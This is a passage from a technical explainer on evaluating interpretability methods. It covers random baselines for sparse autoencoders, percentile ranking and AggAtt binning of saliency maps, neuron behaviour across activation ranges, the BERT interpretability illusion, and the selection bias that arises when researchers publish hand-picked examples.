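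### What the partly random SAEs still learn

The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, so it depends mostly on the encoder. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so they keep most of what this score measures. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Scores therefore fell when the activation patterns were random. Still, an encoder trained around nearly random directions produces surprisingly readable features, which suggests that readable features don't require the right directions.

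The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given true feature. By choosing *u* well, training can raise this to about 0.6.

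Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction. This rules out a close match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for editing. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With frozen directions drawn the same way, the score was 0.56. Probing scores barely changed, which makes sense because probing uses only the feature activations, not the directions.

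An edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5 on the editing metric, because it fails to make the intended change but preserves everything else. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in probing, yet it scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. This small gap is weak evidence about random features, because the SAE with the frozen decoder reproduced nothing. The result for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because both scores are well above 0.5.

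Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs did better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equal performance.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

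In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not indicate how many of the true features an SAE had recovered.

The SAEs recovered a low percentage of the features, but almost all of those were among the most common. Given the range of frequencies in the test, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data without finding most of the features, and some of those it misses occur only a few times in a million samples.

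Rare features don't fully explain the failure. When all features were equally common, the same three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The failure therefore depends on the type of SAE, but TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the real language model, where its frozen versions also remained competitive.

### Deciding what a near-tie means

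A small gap between a trained SAE and its baseline could mean that the metric is too easy, that the SAE learned little, or that the baseline learned a lot. In sparse probing, an easy metric is probably part of the reason. The test uses the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and among that many, some will correlate with the concept by chance.

Some evidence also suggests that standard SAEs rely on their random starting directions. In one training run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most of its directions had barely moved, and 86% at the end. This doesn't show where the directions ended up, and the last few percentage points may depend on important features.

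An SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder would help explain why the partly random baselines score well. If it also scored close to 0.90 for interpretability, the metric would clearly be too easy. A much lower score would suggest that the partly random ones do well because of what they learn. Korznikov and colleagues tried fully random SAEs on the image model CLIP, but compared the features only by eye. Some trained features showed a clearer concept, while many in the middle layers were ambiguous.

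For new types of SAE, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

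## Finding where an example lies in the distribution

Baselines help the researcher judge whether her finch map depends on what the network learned. Leavitt and Morcos recommend judging whether the map is typical by examining where it lies in the distribution of the quantity of interest, which here is the beak score (the localisation score for the beak box).

### Ranking one photograph among many

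The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the reference population, which is the set of images to rank the example among.
2. Compute the quantity for every image in it, with the same saliency method and settings.
3. Plot all the scores, for example as a histogram.
4. Mark the published example on the plot.
5. Print the maps at fixed percentiles next to it, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th.

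If she fixes the percentiles in advance, she has no say in which other photographs readers see.

The empirical distribution function gives the share of the population that scores *s* or less. For *n* images, it is

*F*(*s*) = (number of images with a score of at most *s*) ÷ *n*

The percentile position of an example is the share of the population that scores below it. In the researcher's set of 500 finches, 480 photographs score below 0.62, 19 score above it, and one is the published photograph itself (all the finch numbers are invented). The published photograph is therefore at the 96th percentile (480/500), while *F*(0.62), which also counts the photograph itself, is 481/500, or 0.962. The two values differ more when many images tie. If 100 of the 500 maps scored exactly 0, each would have a percentile position of 0, although *F*(0) would be 0.2.

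If the 500 photographs are a random sample from a larger collection, the percentile is an estimate. Its standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 500), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true percentile is probably between the 94th and 98th. With 50 photographs, the standard error would be about three times as large.

The plot is needed because a median may not describe any photograph. If half the maps scored 0.05 and half 0.53, the median would be 0.29, as it is in her set, but no map would score near that. The network might then use the beak in one kind of photograph and something else in the other.

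A rank is also only as informative as the measure used to compute it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) plots the scores of individual images for six network architectures, showing the full range and the middle half of the scores. Its method leads clearly on intersection over union but much less clearly on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a map correctly marks as object or background. If a beak fills 8% of a photograph, a map that marks nothing as object has a pixel accuracy of 92%. Many maps would score close to that, so trivial differences would decide their ranks.

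### Choosing the reference population

The same score of 0.62 can have quite different ranks:

| Reference population | Photographs | Scoring below 0.62 | Percentile position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finches | 500 | 480 | 96th |
| Finches that the network classifies correctly | 400 | 380 | 95th |
| Finch close-ups | 100 | 82 | 82nd |
| Birds of all species | 5,000 | 4,400 | 88th |

The published photograph is a close-up, and a beak that takes up more of the image tends to get a larger share of the attribution. The photograph's score is less unusual among other close-ups. It ranks lower among all birds than among finches because the set of all birds includes species with very large bills, such as toucans.

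The population an example is ranked against should match the claim. If a researcher captions a picture of a finch "The network looks at the beak", the natural population is all finch photographs. If she leaves out the photographs the network misclassifies, her caption should say that the claim applies only when the network recognises a finch. She should choose the population before she sees the ranks. Otherwise she could choose only close-ups because her example looks more ordinary among them, at the 82nd percentile.

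Reporting results for two populations is often better than choosing one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports pointing game results for a full test set and for a subset of difficult images. The pointing game counts an attribution map as correct if its brightest point lies on the object. A large object is easy to hit by chance, so a good result on the full set could hide poor results on harder images.

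Wrong predictions can be informative too. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, score every image by comparing the region that a saliency method marks with a region that people have outlined. They use the same three overlap measures as Zhao and colleagues. Combining these scores with whether the prediction is correct gives eight patterns:

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
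|---|---|---|
| High intersection over union | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Low intersection over union | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| High saliency coverage, low ground-truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground-truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |

A high score among the wrong predictions can point to a problem with the labels. In one "confuser", the map matched the object well, but the network predicted "motor scooter" for a photograph labelled "moped". A single ranking of all images would place this photograph next to the correct predictions with the highest scores.

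### How AggAtt summarises a whole dataset

Choosing maps at five fixed percentiles still shows the reader only five of them. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) proposes AggAtt, which sorts all the maps by score and averages them in groups.

Averaging works best if the region of interest is in the same place in every image. Beaks appear in different places, so Rao and colleagues build artificial images by arranging four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid. They compute the saliency map for the class in the top-left cell. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They make 500 grids from 2,000 photographs.

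The localisation score uses the top-left cell as its region. A map with no positive attribution scores 0, while a uniform map scores 1 ÷ *n*² on an *n*×*n* grid, which is the cell's share of the area. This is 0.25 for a 2×2 grid and about 0.11 for a 3×3 grid, which Rao and colleagues also use for the small images of CIFAR-10. A score of 0.25 therefore equals that of a uniform map on a 2×2 grid but is more than twice that of a uniform map on a 3×3 grid.

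They then sort the maps from the highest score to the lowest and divide them into six bins. AggAtt counts from the top, so its "0–2%" bin contains the best maps, which have the highest percentile positions:

| AggAtt bin | Maps out of 500 | Percentile positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 10 | 98 to 100 |
| 2–5% | 15 | 95 to 98 |
| 5–50% | 225 | 50 to 95 |
| 50–95% | 225 | 5 to 50 |
| 95–98% | 15 | 2 to 5 |
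| 98–100% | 10 | 0 to 2 |

A map at the 96th percentile, like the researcher's, would belong in the 2–5% bin.

When two maps have the same score, Rao and colleagues rank the one with more positive attribution in the target cell higher. They then average the maps in each bin pixel by pixel. All the averages for one saliency method share a brightness scale, so a bin with weak attribution looks faint. Rao and colleagues also print the image and map at the median position of each bin, which gives readers real examples that nobody picked by eye.

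### What the best and worst maps look like

Rao and colleagues found that saliency methods typically performed consistently over a wide range of inputs but deviated significantly in the tails (the best and worst cases), which is why the outer bins are so small. Sorting puts the extreme maps in the tails, so some deviation there is inevitable, and the useful information is what the failures have in common.

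In the worst bins, Grad-CAM often highlighted other cells that contained features consistent with the target class. Such a map may be faithful, since the network may really use those features. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version where the other cells could not influence the class score. They put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Grad-CAM highlighted both, which was certainly wrong because only one of them could influence the score.

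RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, was less consistent. When applied to the input image, it localised well for about half the grids and produced noisy maps for the rest, so a single example could make it look either good or bad.

In their 2023 extension, Rao and colleagues tested seven convolutional networks and added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network. They kept the same bins and again reported consistent results for most inputs and deviations in the tails. They write that AggAtt "eliminates any inadvertent biases from the choice of examples". That is true of the choice of maps within the dataset, but they chose the dataset's photographs using the 99% threshold, which excludes those the network is less sure about. The maps for the excluded photographs could well be worse.

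The 2023 extension leaves vision transformers to future work. *DAVE* (2026) has since applied the grid score to several, but a localisation score alone doesn't show whether the tails behave as they do in convolutional networks.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) use the AggAtt bins to test robustness. They add noise to an image many times and check whether each pixel stays in the most important half. They then label each pixel reliably important, reliably unimportant or undecided. For ResNet-18, they show the median example from every bin. When they applied Guided Backprop to the input image, it mainly highlighted edges, regardless of which cell the edges were in.

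An image's rank also depends on the saliency method. Rao and colleagues compared the scores of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with those of integrated gradients at the input, using the network VGG11. The rank correlation was 0.34, but it rose to 0.80 when they blurred the integrated-gradients maps. An image near the top for one method may therefore be near the middle for another, so a report should always give the method and its settings along with the percentile.

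### What an averaged map hides

An average may not look like any of the maps in its bin. If half the maps are bright on the left of the target cell and half on the right, their average is moderately bright on both sides. Averaging 225 maps with independent noise also reduces the noise by a factor of 15 (√225), so a method that produces speckled maps can have a smooth average.

The averages also can't support a claim about beaks, because a map gets the full score for a bird in the top-left cell whether it highlights the beak, the wing or the branch. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't evaluate attributions within the target cell.

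*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) avoids the problem of position by averaging attributions over named parts of the image instead of pixels. A part such as a mane can appear anywhere in the image, so the method doesn't need a grid. In a controlled test with watermarks, the average attribution was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

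The paper offers two averages. The relative average includes only images that contain the part, while the absolute average counts a missing part as zero. Suppose the beak is visible in 300 of the 500 finch photographs and the relative average of its attribution is 0.04. The absolute average is then 0.024. The relative average suits claims about visible beaks and the absolute average suits claims about finch photographs in general, but neither shows how much the beak's attribution varies between photographs.

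A network may also recognise the same class in several ways. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) measure how relevant each neuron in a layer is to a prediction, which gives a list of numbers for each prediction. For each class, they fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these lists. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, which they illustrate with the closest training image. One prototype might represent flamingos photographed close up and another flamingos at a distance.

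The model of the class also assigns each list a likelihood, which can be used to rank a single prediction. A low likelihood means that the prediction is unusual, and subtracting the nearest prototype from its list shows why. In one flamingo photograph, for example, the network relied less than usual on red colour and more than usual on water.

The prototypes also exposed errors in the training data, such as a group of buses labelled "passenger car". However, researchers have to choose the number of Gaussians, and if they choose too few, the model merges the different strategies it should separate.

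### How many random examples are enough

Some papers print randomly chosen examples instead of a distribution. How much these examples show about the distribution depends on how many there are and whether the authors picked among them.

If a researcher draws *N* images at random and publishes the one with the highest score, its average percentile position is

*N* ÷ (*N* + 1)

The *N* images divide the population into *N* + 1 groups that are equally large on average, and only one of these groups lies above the best image. The best of 4 is therefore at the 80th percentile on average, the best of 9 at the 90th and the best of 99 at the 99th. The finch map is at the 96th percentile, about where the best of 25 would fall.

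The percentile shows that the published map is as favourable as one readers would expect from a fairly thorough search, but it doesn't prove that the researcher looked at 25 maps. The best of 10 maps reaches the 96th percentile about a third of the time, and the map for a single random image does so 4% of the time.

Without any picking, random examples can put a limit on how often a method fails. Suppose the researcher decides in advance what counts as a failure, such as a beak score below 0.1, and then draws *n* photographs that all turn out clean. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that she can't rule out at 95% confidence:

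*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean random examples | Failure rate she can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Most figures don't have room for ten examples, and even if all ten are clean, the method could still fail on about a quarter of all images. If one of the ten is a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 39%. A researcher would then need 93 examples with no more than one failure to bring that limit below 5%.

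How often a model fails can affect whether people will use it. Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist exploring a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. In some images the network relied on the surrounding skin, or on artefacts that appeared only in benign images. The dermatologist was willing to tolerate a few such cases but, after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model".

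Boggust and colleagues suggest that randomly selected images might not have revealed the problem or how common it was, but they didn't test this. A large enough random sample would reveal both, but if a problem affects 5% of images, ten random examples will miss it 60% of the time.

Random examples also rarely show the extremes. Ten of them have only an 18% chance of including at least one from the worst 2%, while a figure with fixed percentiles can always include one. But fixed percentiles depend on the score, and random examples can reveal faults that the score doesn't measure, such as a beak box in the wrong place, so it's worth printing a few of each.

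### Ranking the lead over a baseline

A percentile compares a map only with other maps from the same method, so even a useless method has a map at the 96th percentile. *READ* (2026), which studies saliency maps for video, uses a fixed map of the centre as a control. The control scores a perfect 1.00 for contiguity, the share of highlighted cells with at least one highlighted neighbour, although it doesn't depend on the video, the model or the class. A map could therefore rank near the top for contiguity among maps from its own method and still score below the control.

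The researcher can combine rank and baseline by ranking the photographs by their saliency score minus their edge score. This difference is 0.21 for the published photograph. If 440 of the 500 photographs have a smaller difference, the published photograph is at the 88th percentile on this measure, compared with the 96th for its raw saliency score. It stood out partly because the beak has unusually sharp edges.

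The distribution of the differences also shows how often the saliency map scores higher than the baseline. Suppose the saliency map scores higher on 270 photographs and the edge map on 230. If each map were equally likely to score higher on any photograph, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the researcher can't rule out chance at the 5% level. She can repeat the comparison with her randomised model by ranking the published photograph's lead of 0.24 among the leads for all 500 photographs.

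## Reading a neuron or feature across its whole range of activation

The nine photographs used to name the "beak neuron" are all at very high percentiles of its activation, because the researcher picked the ones that activate it most. They show what activates the neuron strongly, but its weaker activations may be responses to something else.

### Why a noise detector's optimal input can be a grey square

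Huszár's imaginary neuron, which detects static but has a plain grey square as its optimal input, is an extreme case. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number measures how far a pixel's red, green or blue value is from mid-grey. In standard Gaussian noise, each number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the length of the image (the square root of the sum of the squares) is close to √150,528, or about 388. The standard deviation of that length is only about 0.7, so practically every noise image has a length between 385 and 391.

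The probability density of a noise image *x* is proportional to exp(−‖*x*‖²/2), so it is highest at the grey square, where every number is 0. The density is far lower 388 units away from it, but there is so much more space at that distance that nearly all samples fall there.

Suppose the neuron's activation is the logarithm of this density, *a*(*x*) = *c* − ‖*x*‖²/2. *Feature Visualization*, whose pictures Huszár discusses, optimises an image by following the derivative of the activation at each step. For this neuron the derivative is −*x*, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies the whole image by 0.9. After 50 steps, the image's length has fallen from 388 to about 2. The procedure has taken the kind of image the neuron detects and faded it to grey.

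Huszár adds in his 2017 post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, that the most probable image under correlated noise can be the same grey square. Two neurons that detect different kinds of noise could therefore have the same optimal input. He concludes that when an optimised image looks unlike the photographs that activate a neuron, the difference is little reason to think the neuron detects something other than what the photographs suggest.

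Leavitt and Morcos describe static as what this neuron "most strongly responds to". With the formula above, that is true only among images that occur in a dataset, because the grey square's activation is higher. The example also depends on the formula, since a neuron that measured how close an image's length is to 388 would respond most strongly to static. Huszár says only that the optimal input "may" look like a grey square.

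Real photographs avoid this problem, but the ones that activate a neuron most strongly can still leave out part of what it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers, although none of its top nine images contains one. The optimised images were a better guide to this unit because they partly showed its response to flowers. Another unit's top nine images are all human faces, but the unit also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

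### What lower activations show in image models

CLIP-Dissect automatically labels a neuron by matching its activations to words, using a model trained on images and their captions. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) checked the labels on random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label, even though the method had rated these neurons the most interpretable. Labels for colours fit these wider ranges better than labels for more complex concepts did.

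Some of this drift is inevitable, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, because a dataset may contain few images of each complex concept. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron detected one class perfectly, that class's 50 images would fill the top 0.1% of its activations, and the rest of the top 1% would have to show something else. It matters how strongly the neuron responds to those other images, which a percentile alone doesn't show.

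*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, sorts images by activation instead of rank. It divides the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight equal intervals and plots which classes appear in each. Neuron 136 in a late layer of the classifier ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different types at different levels. A researcher who saw only the top images would miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals and might name neuron 140 after one type of bird.

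In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) group each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, so the boundaries depend on the data. For each cluster, they search for the best-matching combination of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky". In a ResNet-18 network, lower activations often matched general concepts such as buildings, and higher ones matched more specific objects. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts, and another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels.

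Earlier work found that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random neurons and found that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range, though they caution that these judgements are subjective. Labelling five clusters per neuron also gives more chances of a mismatch than labelling one. If each cluster independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such cluster. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that lower activations are more mixed than the highest ones.

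Mid-range images can also expose a shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart in simple synthetic images. They biased the training data so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the case they illustrate, this shortcut held for about 60% of the training images.

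The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, and their positions showed no sign of the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues also took six random images from near the point where the score changes from positive to negative. Three weren't squares but were on the left, and one was a square on the left. The other two were squares elsewhere, which may explain their low scores. Accuracy would not have revealed the bias, because a weak bias like this one improved results on unbiased test images.

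Six images are very few. If a third of all shapes were on the left, three randomly chosen non-squares would all be on the left about 4% of the time. O'Mahony and colleagues also knew what bias to look for, and they studied an output unit, where a score near zero means the network is undecided. A hidden neuron has no such midpoint, so it is less clear which of its mid-range images would be informative.

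### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs

Weaker activations matter little if they don't affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng tested whether they do in ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest-ranked image.

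| Images included, strongest first | Share of the effect, first layer | Share of the effect, last group of layers | Share of the effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.03% has about nine times the average effect, but these images are so rare that together they account for almost none of the total effect. This matters for automatic labelling methods such as MILAN, which uses only the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses only the top 100.

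The measure adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. If removing a neuron slightly helps on half the weakly activating images and slightly hurts on the other half, all of those changes count, even though they cancel out on average. The table may therefore overstate how much the weakly activating images contribute to the network's performance.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", fitted to its whole range of activation. They test a description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new images. For ResNet-50, their best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. They also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. On a scale where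 always predicting the average activation scores 0 and a perfect description scores 1, their best version scored 0.07, so even a description of the whole range leaves out most of what the neuron contributes.

### One neuron, four datasets

The apparent meaning of a unit can also depend on which dataset supplies the examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched 624,712 sentences for those that most activate neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels.

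On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, with the same model, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, again with the same model, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or sentences drawn at random. Two people examined each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

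| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The comparison with random sentences shows that people weren't imagining most of the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron is special. The neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

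Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

The second reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Sentences at the edge of the space in any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale that runs to 1, the overlap between these two groups of distances averaged 0.026 for sentence sets with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are low,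 so other causes may matter too.

The third reason is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed widely, from 0.56 patterns per direction to 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed that 1%, and even when they removed the most unusual 10%.

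Part of the illusion may also come from comparing different activation levels. When the researchers compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any from the other. An apparent change of meaning could then be the difference between a neuron's strong and moderate responses, as with the snow and the dogs. Researchers can check this by reporting raw activations and comparing sentences from different datasets at the same level.

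Bolukbasi and colleagues also found signs that some meanings carry over between datasets. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four datasets, but practically none would by chance. Trends across the whole range therefore revealed some stable structure that wasn't visible in the top ten sentences.

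The results come from one older language model, mostly from its last layer. Still, the researcher with the beak neuron can easily run the same test. If her dataset contains only birds, all the top photographs will show birds, whatever the neuron detects. If she also tries photographs of household objects, the top ones might show scissors and pliers, and "beak neuron" would be too narrow a name.

### Precision and recall by activation band

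The researcher records the neuron's activation on 10,000 mixed photographs, 1,000 of which show a beak. The activations range from 0 to 10. She divides this range into five bands and counts the photographs in each that show a beak (all numbers for the beak neuron are invented). Precision is the share of photographs in a band that show a beak. Recall is the share of all 1,000 beak photographs that fall in that band or a higher one.

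| Activation | Photographs | With a beak | Precision in this band | Recall at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 2% |
| 6–8 | 80 | 68 | 85% | 9% |
| 4–6 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 27% |
| 2–4 | 1,600 | 320 | 20% | 59% |
| 0–2 | 8,000 | 413 | 5% | 100% |

Her nine published photographs come from the top band, where almost every photograph shows a beak, but that band contains only 2% of all beak photographs. She can accurately say that when this neuron is very active, the photograph almost always shows a beak. It would be misleading to say that the neuron detects beaks, because 41% of beak photographs hardly activate it and most photographs in the 2–4 band show something else.

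She should hide the activations from whoever labels the photographs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues hid the source of their sentences, since someone who expects a beak is more likely to see one. Labelling 10,000 photographs takes a long time, but if she labelled only 50 from each band, she would estimate precision well in the top bands but recall poorly. In the lowest band, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, or 250 of its 8,000 photographs. Even with exact counts in the other bands, the estimated recall at 2 or above could easily be anywhere from 47% to 78%. The lowest band therefore needs the largest sample.

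### Intervals, quantiles and weighted samples

To illustrate the whole range in a figure, she has to decide how many photographs to take from each band. Even intervals give each band the same number. Quantiles divide the photographs into equally large groups by rank and take the same number from each group. Importance weighting draws photographs in proportion to how much they matter, for instance by their activation. Here is how many of 20 photographs each method would take from each band on average, if the average activation is 0.3 in the lowest band and at the midpoint of each of the others:

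| Activation | Even intervals | Five quantile groups | Weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 6–8 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 4–6 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2–4 | 4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 0–2 | 4 | 16 | 5.1 |

Intervals of equal width are best for showing how the neuron's response changes with its activation. However, they make the rare strong responses look as common as the weak ones, and their width depends on the maximum activation. A single photograph with an activation of 50 would widen each interval to 10 units, so all the other photographs would fall into the lowest one.

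Quantiles show what the neuron usually does, much like a random sample, but they almost never include its strongest responses. Quantiles also work badly for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, the other 99% have an activation of zero. It makes more sense to take quantiles of the non-zero activations and add a separate sample of inputs that don't activate the feature.

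Weighting by activation falls in between. But a strong activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, so researchers who have measured the effect, as Oikarinen and Weng did, can use it as the weight instead. For an average neuron in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, a sample of 100 images weighted by effect would include about 2 from the top 0.2%, 12 from the rest of the top 2%, 26 from the rest of the top 10%, 45 from the rest of the top half and 15 from the bottom half.

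The choice also affects any average. Suppose the researcher wants a single figure for how often photographs with an activation of 2 or more show a beak. Averaging the precision of the four bands equally gives 65%, and weighting photographs by activation gives about 36%. Counting each photograph once gives 29%, which is the correct answer to her question. If she samples by even intervals, she has to weight each band's precision by the number of photographs in the band.

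Automatic methods for describing units involve the same choice. Oikarinen and Weng describe a 2023 method for language models in which GPT-4 received the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron, wrote an explanation and used it to predict activations on new excerpts. Most explanations scored close to zero when the predictions replaced the real activations on randomly chosen excerpts.

### When the strongest examples are the right evidence

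Weak activations may be mostly noise. La Rosa and colleagues found that 93% of the lowest-activation clusters in their ResNet-18 matched only vague labels such as "black or blue or grey". The share fell to 37% in the second-lowest clusters and to 1% or less in the top three. When they ran the same search on untrained networks, all the clusters got labels of this kind, so the search appears to return such labels when activations are random. A researcher who gave the lowest cluster as much weight as the others would probably be interpreting noise.

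An activation's distance from zero seems to be what matters. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer in another network, DenseNet-161, where activations can be negative. The middle cluster, which contained the values near zero, was vague 95% of the time, compared with 5% for each of the lowest and highest clusters. For a unit like this, the most negative activations need examples too.

Giving every image equal weight can also produce worse descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng used simple cosine similarity to match words to each neuron's activations across the whole dataset, only one of the eight neurons shown got an adequate label. They suggest that this measure gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, with slightly more weight on the strongest activations.

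Top examples are enough for a claim about strong activations alone. If a monitoring system raises an alarm only when a feature exceeds 8, its users mainly need to know what inputs above 8 look like. They also need the recall to know what share of cases the alarm will miss. Top examples can also show that a unit responds to something at all. They aren't enough for a claim about everything a unit does or about its role in the network.

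The researcher can test whether the weaker activations matter by setting all activations below 4 to zero and measuring how well the network recognises birds. If accuracy and the class scores barely change, she can reasonably describe the neuron by the 400 photographs that reach 4 or more, about a third of which don't show a beak. If accuracy drops, her description has to cover the weaker activations too. She should repeat the test while also removing weak activations from the other neurons in the layer, because many small contributions can add up.

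## Accounting for selection and reporting the examples

The finch map's percentile doesn't tell readers how the researcher came to publish it, or which of her other choices improved the picture.

### Where selection enters

| What she chooses | How the choice can flatter the result |
|---|---|
| Photograph | She shows the map that falls most neatly on the beak |
| Class | She reports finches and leaves out species whose maps fall on branches |
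| Unit | She shows the one unit whose top photographs all contain beaks |
| Layer | She computes the maps at the layer where they look cleanest |
| Method | She tries several saliency methods and keeps one |
| Settings | She adjusts the smoothing or colour scale until the beak stands out |
| Random seed | She trains several networks and shows the one that fits the claim |

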